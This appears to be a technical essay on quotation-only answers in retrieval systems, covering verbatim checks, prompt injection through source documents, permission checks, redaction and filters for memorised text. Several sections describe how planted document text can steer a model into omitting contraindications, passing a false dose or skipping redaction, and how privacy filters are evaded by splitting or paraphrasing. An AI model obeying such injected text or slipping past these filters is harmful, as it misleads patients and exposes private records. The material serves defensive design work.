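| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Show only quotations | Any mismatch between claim and quotation | Misleading selection, or no direct answer |
| Put quotations in a template that the developer wrote | False framing by the model | Misleading selection, or a template that doesn't suit the question |
| Choose the quotations before writing the claims | Claims written before the model has any evidence | The model may still add to the evidence or misstate it |
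| Have a second model judge support | The unsupported claims it recognises | Wrong approvals and wrong rejections |

For a question about a drug limit, showing only quotations is safest, because two sentences of the guideline answer it. Quotations alone work less well for the other kinds of question in the clinical study. A nurse who asks how to explain a treatment to a worried patient needs more than a list of recommendations, and some questions about a particular patient require combining several passages. A fixed template can add a heading such as "What the guideline says about dose", but it can't combine passages.

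Choosing quotations first keeps the model's explanation and reduces the need to find evidence afterwards. *Attribute First, then Generate* reports that making citations much shorter had little effect on how accurately they matched the text, but they may be too short for some uses. *LAQuer* (2025), a later comparison, found that this method's evidence for a sentence averaged 36 characters. "The limit may be raised to 10 mg" has 32, and the full sentence with the specialist review has 59, so a quotation of average length could omit the review. For a guideline, the system should extend each piece of evidence to a whole sentence before the model starts writing.

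Software can also catch some additions without a judging model by checking that every number in a claim occurs in the attached quotations. This would flag the 12 weeks in the aspirin example and the paper's other published example, in which GLM-5.2 gave exact dose ranges for two cholesterol drugs but its quotation contained none. The check would miss "with food", and it would wrongly flag a correct calculation or a patient's age taken from the question. But it takes very little compute and gives the same result every time, so it makes sense to run it before a judging model.

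When either check finds an unsupported detail, the system can search the retrieved sections for a passage that contains it, as Zhang and colleagues did in the clinical study, and add that passage as a quotation. If there is no such passage, the model can rewrite the claim without the detail, and the new version goes through the same checks. If the new version also fails, the system can drop the claim and show only the original quotation, which has already passed the verbatim check.

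## Hostile and confidential text in the source documents

Showing only verified quotations is safe if the source text is trustworthy and the reader has permission to see it, but the verbatim check tests neither condition. If an outsider can add a page to the document collection, sentences from that page will pass the check, and so will sentences from a private medical record stored there.

### Documents that contain instructions

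Prompt injection is possible because a model receives its instructions and the retrieved text as a single input. Microsoft explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that the victim is the person using the model and the hostile text can arrive in a web page, email, shared document or plain text file.

Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Developers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no such separation, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the usual defences all try to impose one. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The agency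 suggests treating the model as a "confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that an outsider can trick into using its powers on their behalf. Developers should then limit what a tricked model can do, as well as try to prevent the trick.

A common defence is to mark the retrieved text, for example with a symbol around it or between its words, and tell the model not to obey marked text. Microsoft calls this a probabilistic defence because it only makes an attack less likely to succeed, whereas a deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. *PARSE* (2026), a paper on protecting systems that read professional documents, points out that marking gives the model no useful signal when the hostile text resembles ordinary document content.

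### What exact copying stops

A verbatim check deterministically rejects any quoted text that isn't in the source. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a safeguard for links that also relies on exact matching. Opening a link sends the full address to the website, so an address that a model has written could contain private details from the conversation. ChatGPT therefore loads an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to conversations, has already recorded that exact address. Such an address is unlikely to contain the user's secrets because it existed independently of the conversation.

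A quotation works the same way. If a link occurs in the source, someone wrote it before the user asked the question, so the model can't have added anything from the conversation. The match has to be exact, because a tolerance of 15% would let the model change 15 characters of a 100-character link, which is enough to insert a phone number.

The check can also keep the developer's instructions, earlier messages and other users' files out of quotations, but only if the software searches the source documents alone. If it searches everything in the model's input, quotations from the instructions can also pass.

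OpenAI warns that its safeguard doesn't make the page behind a link trustworthy. Similarly, a link that an attacker wrote into a source document will pass the verbatim check. The system should therefore display quotations as plain text, without clickable links or images that load automatically. It should display free text the same way, because the check doesn't cover it and a model-written heading could contain an invented link.

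### What exact copying lets through

Suppose someone adds this sentence to a copy of the drug guideline:

> "Patients with reduced kidney function may receive 50 mg of the drug per day."

The strictest string search accepts the altered sentence, source replacement displays it faithfully, and a comparison of protected words finds no difference, because all three compare the output with the altered document. A model judging support would also approve the claim that such patients may take 50 mg. Software that looks for prompt injection would miss the sentence because it contains no instruction.

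Hostile text can also influence which genuine sentences the reader sees. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discuss a chatbot that answers questions from medication leaflets. In one design, the model finds the relevant parts of a leaflet and the software displays only those. All the text shown is genuine, but a hostile user could still cause the model to leave out contraindications, the reasons a patient shouldn't take the drug.

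In that example, the leaflets are trustworthy and the attacker is the user, so the attack mostly harms the user's own answer. An instruction hidden in a document could cause the same omission for someone who asked an honest question. With the drug guideline, the reader might see the specialist exception but not the two serious bleeds, and nothing on the screen would look wrong.

Requiring more quotations doesn't solve this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a shopping assistant that must cite customer reviews for each advantage and drawback of a product. The citations can help a user confirm that the recommended product meets some criterion, but they may not show why the assistant rejected the others. A review that manipulated the model into rejecting a competing product could go unnoticed.

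Their remedy is to process each review separately, have the model fill in fixed categories such as "easy to use", and let the system combine the results. A hostile review can then affect only its own entry, and its author could have achieved much the same by writing a glowing review. A quotation system can likewise extract passages from one document at a time. KR Labs' extractor sends small documents to the model in batches, which saves time but could let text in one document influence what the model extracts from another.

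Even if a model processes each document separately, a hostile document can still contain many passages that look relevant. If the system displays five passages, it should limit how many can come from any one document. It also needs to rank passages from different documents without having a model read them all together, since that would again let text in one document influence how the model treats the others.

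### Passing extracts to another model

Many systems give the extracted passages to a second model, which may write a heading, judge whether a passage supports a claim, or act on the information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design in which a "quarantined" model reads untrusted text but can't use any tools, such as email. They warn that hostile text can still control this model's output, which may contain further injections.

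Limiting the quarantined model to quotations doesn't protect the next model. If the quarantined model selects the hostile sentence, the next model receives it unchanged, whereas rewording might have removed the harmful part. *PARSE* lists paraphrasing as a defence that works well when injections use distinctive phrasing, although it also rewrites legitimate text. A system that has to preserve wording can't paraphrase the passages it displays.

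A model can write headings without being given the passages. In another design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model with access to tools handles only the names of variables, and ordinary software inserts the contents later. KR Labs' numbered placeholders could work this way if the model that writes the template is given only the question and the number of passages. But that model could then write a heading, such as "The limit is 5 mg because:", that doesn't suit the passages beneath it. A neutral heading written by the developer avoids this mismatch and doesn't require giving a model the passages.

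A model that judges whether quotations support a claim has to read them. The developer can limit the damage from hostile text by giving the model one claim at a time, with that claim's quotations, and accepting only a fixed set of answers, such as "full", "partial" and "none". A hostile quotation could still make the model approve the claim it accompanies, but it couldn't change the verdict on other claims or add text to the answer.

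### What the system needs

Sentences that an attacker plants in a source document pass the verbatim check when quoted, because they are exact copies, so only control over the source can keep them out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, discussing a furniture shop's chatbot, consider internal documents fairly low-risk, partly because the company can probably trace a hostile passage to an employee. They exclude product reviews, which anyone can write. A drug guideline that a hospital downloads once, checks and stores is a much safer source than a live web search.

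Whoever checks a document should read the converted text as well as the original page. Microsoft notes that injected instructions may be invisible to a reader, for instance as white text on a white background. A PDF converter can turn this into ordinary visible text, so the system might quote a sentence that nobody can see in the PDF.

The extraction model also shouldn't have a free-text field. Sentence numbers are the safest output because software can reject everything except a number within the valid range. A field for notes or reasons would give hostile text a way to reach the reader or the next model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that a summary of symptoms "leaves no room for prompt injection" if its format has no open-ended text. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* more cautiously says that fixed formats and isolation greatly reduce the risk but don't fully remove it. That caution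 seems right for a quotation system. Although a sentence number can't contain an instruction, hostile text can still make the model return the wrong one, and the software then replaces that number with whatever the document's author wrote.

Finally, every later step has to treat the extract as data. The OpenAI guide advises developers never to insert untrusted text into developer messages, because models give these priority over a user's messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set a stricter rule that once a model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. An extraction model only needs to read and select text, so a developer can deny it access to email, the web and the file system.

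### Permission before extraction

Quoting a private document reproduces its details word for word, whereas a summary may blur some of them. Private details can leak this way even without an attacker. If an employee asks what happened to patients who took 10 mg and the collection includes individual medical records, the most relevant passage may be one patient's history, which a better extractor is more likely to find.

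The system should check permissions before it searches, and search only documents the user could open directly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the same rule for a booking assistant, which should have no more access to the calendar than the person it acts for. Microsoft's workplace assistant lets administrators label sensitive files and control whether the assistant can use them. If the system emails its answer or posts it in a shared channel, everyone who will see the answer needs permission to open the source documents, not just the person who asked.

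Checking permissions after extraction is too late, because the model has already read the private text and may mention it in a heading or a claim. Even a notice that the system found a relevant passage but can't display it reveals that the passage exists, and that alone may answer a question about a named patient.

Some remedies for misleading quotations can also disclose private text. Extending a passage to a full sentence, or showing the sentences around it, displays words the model didn't select. If the user is permitted to see only part of a document, the software has to check that the extra words are in that part. The fuzzy search must also be limited to permitted text. Otherwise, an inaccurate quotation from an open document could match a similar sentence in a restricted one, and replacing the quotation with the matching source text would display the restricted sentence.

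### Redaction inside a document

Some reports contain both useful findings and patients' names, so controlling access to whole documents isn't enough. The simplest approach is to tell the answering model what to withhold. *Redacted Contextual Question Answering with Generative Large Language Models* (Lichtefeld, Cecil and colleagues, 2024) tested this with synopses of ten films and television episodes. The model answered questions under rules such as "Do not include the name of any person or place", and an answer had to be correct and obey the rule.

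GPT-4-turbo succeeded on 92% of questions without a rule and 80% with one. Mistral-7b, a much smaller model, fell from 92% to 48%. These models are old, and some failures were wrong answers rather than leaks. But the test was easy in one respect, because the researchers assumed a trusted user who already had access to the documents and would review each answer before releasing it.

Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, dropped the assumption of a trusted user and removed the sensitive text before the answering model could read it. Their system follows these steps:

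1. The data owner writes rules in ordinary language, such as "hide the names of patients".
2. Software splits the documents into chunks and uses embeddings to attach each rule to the chunks it most resembles.
3. When a user asks a question, the software retrieves the relevant chunks, ranks the rules attached to them and keeps the highest-ranked.
4. A language model applies those rules to the chunks without seeing the user's question.
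5. The answering model receives the question and the redacted text.

The fourth step follows a principle that the researchers call prompt sanitisation. If an untrusted person will see a model's output, the model's input must not contain both unfiltered private data and that person's unfiltered question. This prevents an injection in the question from affecting the redaction.

They tried two kinds of redaction. In one, the model marks sensitive words and software replaces them with a placeholder. In the other, the model rewrites the passage without the sensitive details. For comparison, they also put the rules in the answering prompt, as Lichtefeld and colleagues had done. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B, on invented articles. The privacy score is the average share of relevant rules that an answer complied with. The completeness score, from 0 to 1, measures how much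 of the permitted information the answer contained.

| Method | Privacy, ordinary question | Privacy, question with an injection | Completeness, ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the answering prompt | 50% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Rewriting beforehand | 73% | 59% | 0.62 |
| Placeholders beforehand | 83% | 78% | 0.60 |

Under attack, the answering model generally repeated all the text it had received instead of doing its task, so the middle column is close to a direct measure of what the redaction missed. Even the best method left about a fifth of the relevant rules broken, which is far too many for medical records. Larger models would probably do better, but Al Masoud and colleagues didn't test any.

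The privacy score may also overstate how well rewriting protects confidential information. The test counts a rule as broken if the answer contains a "witness word", such as a doctor's name. Rewritten text could identify the same doctor as "the hospital's only heart surgeon" without using the name.

#### Combining redaction with quotation

A quotation system should replace confidential text with placeholders rather than rewrite the passage, because a rewritten passage can't be quoted verbatim. If the hospital wants to hide the trial's numbers, the guideline's last sentence becomes "In the trial, [removed] patients who took 10 mg had a serious bleed", and the remaining words still match the original exactly.

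Every later step then has to use the redacted text as its source instead of the original. If source replacement still uses the original, it can undo the redaction. The redacted sentence has 13 words, counting the placeholder, and 12 of them appear in the same order within a 16-word stretch of the original sentence. That meets LangExtract's default limits for coverage and density, so a fuzzy search with those limits could find the original and put "two of the 40" back. A system that uses sentence numbers would also restore the redacted words if it copied sentences from the unredacted file.

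#### What redaction can't hide

Redaction after retrieval can also fail to hide a private fact. Al Masoud and colleagues give the example of a police database with a rule to hide the names of people who committed minor offences. A user who knows that the database contains only one John Doe asks what offence he committed. The system finds his record, removes the name and answers that a man didn't pay for his parking spot. The user can infer that the man is John Doe, because the system found the record by searching for his name. Redacting the records before the search could prevent this inference, but the owner would have to redact the whole collection again whenever a rule changed.

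The method also depends on trustworthy documents. The model that applies the rules reads the unredacted chunks, so an instruction hidden in a chunk could stop it from redacting. Al Masoud and colleagues assume that only trusted people can add documents, which they consider realistic for a small organisation. A collection that mixes private records with text from outsiders doesn't meet that condition.

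### Requiring a match and forbidding one

If a developer reuses the verbatim check as a privacy filter, blocking any output that matches confidential text, the filter will let paraphrases of that text through. The comparison is the same in both uses, but a paraphrase fails to match, so the verbatim check rejects it and the filter allows it.

Suppose the guideline's sentence about bleeds is confidential. The table compares a strict verbatim check, which searches the full guideline, and a filter that blocks any output containing ten consecutive words of that sentence.

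| Output | Check that requires a match | Filter that forbids a match | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full sentence | Accepts | Blocks | The full result |
| "who took 10 mg had a serious bleed" | Accepts | Lets through | Someone who took 10 mg had a serious bleed |
| "Of 40 people given 10 mg, 2 suffered severe bleeding" | Rejects | Lets through | The full result |
| "two of the 40" | Accepts | Lets through | The full result, if the question supplied the rest |

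The filter stops the complete 16-word sentence but neither of its eight-word halves, one of which is "In the trial, two of the 40 patients". A user could receive the halves in separate answers and put them together, because the filter checks each answer on its own.

Shortening the forbidden stretch to four words would catch both halves and the bare figure, but not the reworded version, whose longest match with the source is "10 mg". Blocking those two words would also block the guideline's permission to raise the dose.

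Fuzzy matching doesn't help much either, because turning the ten-word reworded version into the closest part of the source takes eight word edits. A filter that tolerated that many differences would block a large share of harmless text. A language model could judge whether an answer reveals the result, but for "two of the 40" it would also need to see the question, which comes from the untrusted user.

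Rewriting the source before a model reads it has a similar limit. In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), summarising the retrieved documents eliminated verbatim copying, but the extracted text still scored 0.911 out of 1 for similarity in meaning.

The quotation check and the privacy filter should also normalise text differently. The quotation check needs narrow rules that keep decimal points. The privacy filter can delete all punctuation, which prevents an added comma from hiding a copy and blocks only slightly more than necessary. A shared normalisation function would either make the quotation check too loose or let slightly altered copies through the filter.

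A filter is still useful as an alarm. If it finds a long copy of confidential text in an answer, the permission check or the redaction has failed, and the developer can look for the cause. Confidential text can also leak without setting off the alarm.

### Text memorised in training

Most research on preventing a model from copying text concerns text it memorised in training, rather than text supplied with the question. A developer can check permissions and withhold a supplied document, but permissions have no effect on text already in the model. The research is still useful here because it measures how much copying an exact comparison misses.

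In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues found in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) that Copilot's suggestions sometimes got past this filter even when no one was trying to evade it. Copilot reproduced a software licence with a few misspellings and changed capitals, and other text with different spacing.

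The researchers then built a stricter filter, constrained decoding in reverse, that blocks every token that would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. The model must choose another token but can then return to the memorised text. Some outputs differed from the original by only about one token in ten, and a reader would recognise them as copies.

To save space, the filter stored only sequences that occurred at least ten times in the training data, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. It took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 for a version containing every sequence. A confidential sentence may occur only once, so a developer who wants to protect one can't leave out rare sequences.

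In a test without the filter, Ippolito and colleagues also counted memorised passages using a looser measure of similarity, which found up to twice as many as exact matching. They caution that this measure may include some passages that a person wouldn't consider copies and miss some that a person would.

Cooper and colleagues measured the risk more precisely in March 2026. They gave a model 50 tokens from its training data and calculated how likely it was to continue with the next 50, either exactly or with at most five token edits. The exact probability is easy to calculate, but the near-verbatim probability is a sum over a vast number of slightly different texts. Estimating that sum reliably can require about 100,000 randomly generated continuations per passage.

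They replaced random attempts with a search. At each step, the software keeps the 20 most probable continuations and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. It ends with up to 800 complete continuations and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. The search can miss some variants, so the total is a lower bound. The search takes about as much computation as 20 random attempts.

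Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the model would produce it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Of 10,000 Wikipedia passages tested on OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% were extractable exactly and at least 2.57% were extractable with up to five edits. The rates were close to zero for passages published after the model's training, so the method wasn't simply counting text that any model could guess.

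The gap was also large for Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*. Exact matching missed 1,606 of the 4,324 extractable passages, or 37%. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the probability of an exact copy was zero under the study's settings, so someone looking only for exact copies would not have found the risk in any number of attempts. One passage had no chance of appearing exactly but at least an 86% chance of appearing with small changes.

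Many of the changes were trivial, such as a space after a dash. Normalisation would remove some of them, so an exact search on normalised text would miss less than these figures suggest. But five edits in 50 tokens is a narrow tolerance, and the study didn't count paraphrases. The percentages also don't apply to supplied documents, which the model can copy directly without having memorised them.

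A quotation-only system handles memorised text fairly well, because a passage must occur in a permitted source to pass the check. The check doesn't protect headings and claims, so if a developer fine-tunes an extractor on private records, the model may memorise some of the records and repeat them in headings or claims to users who have no access to the originals. Al Masoud and colleagues exclude this risk by assuming that nobody has fine-tuned the redacting model on sensitive data. A developer who needs such training should redact the examples first, or use a classifier that can only mark words, not write them.
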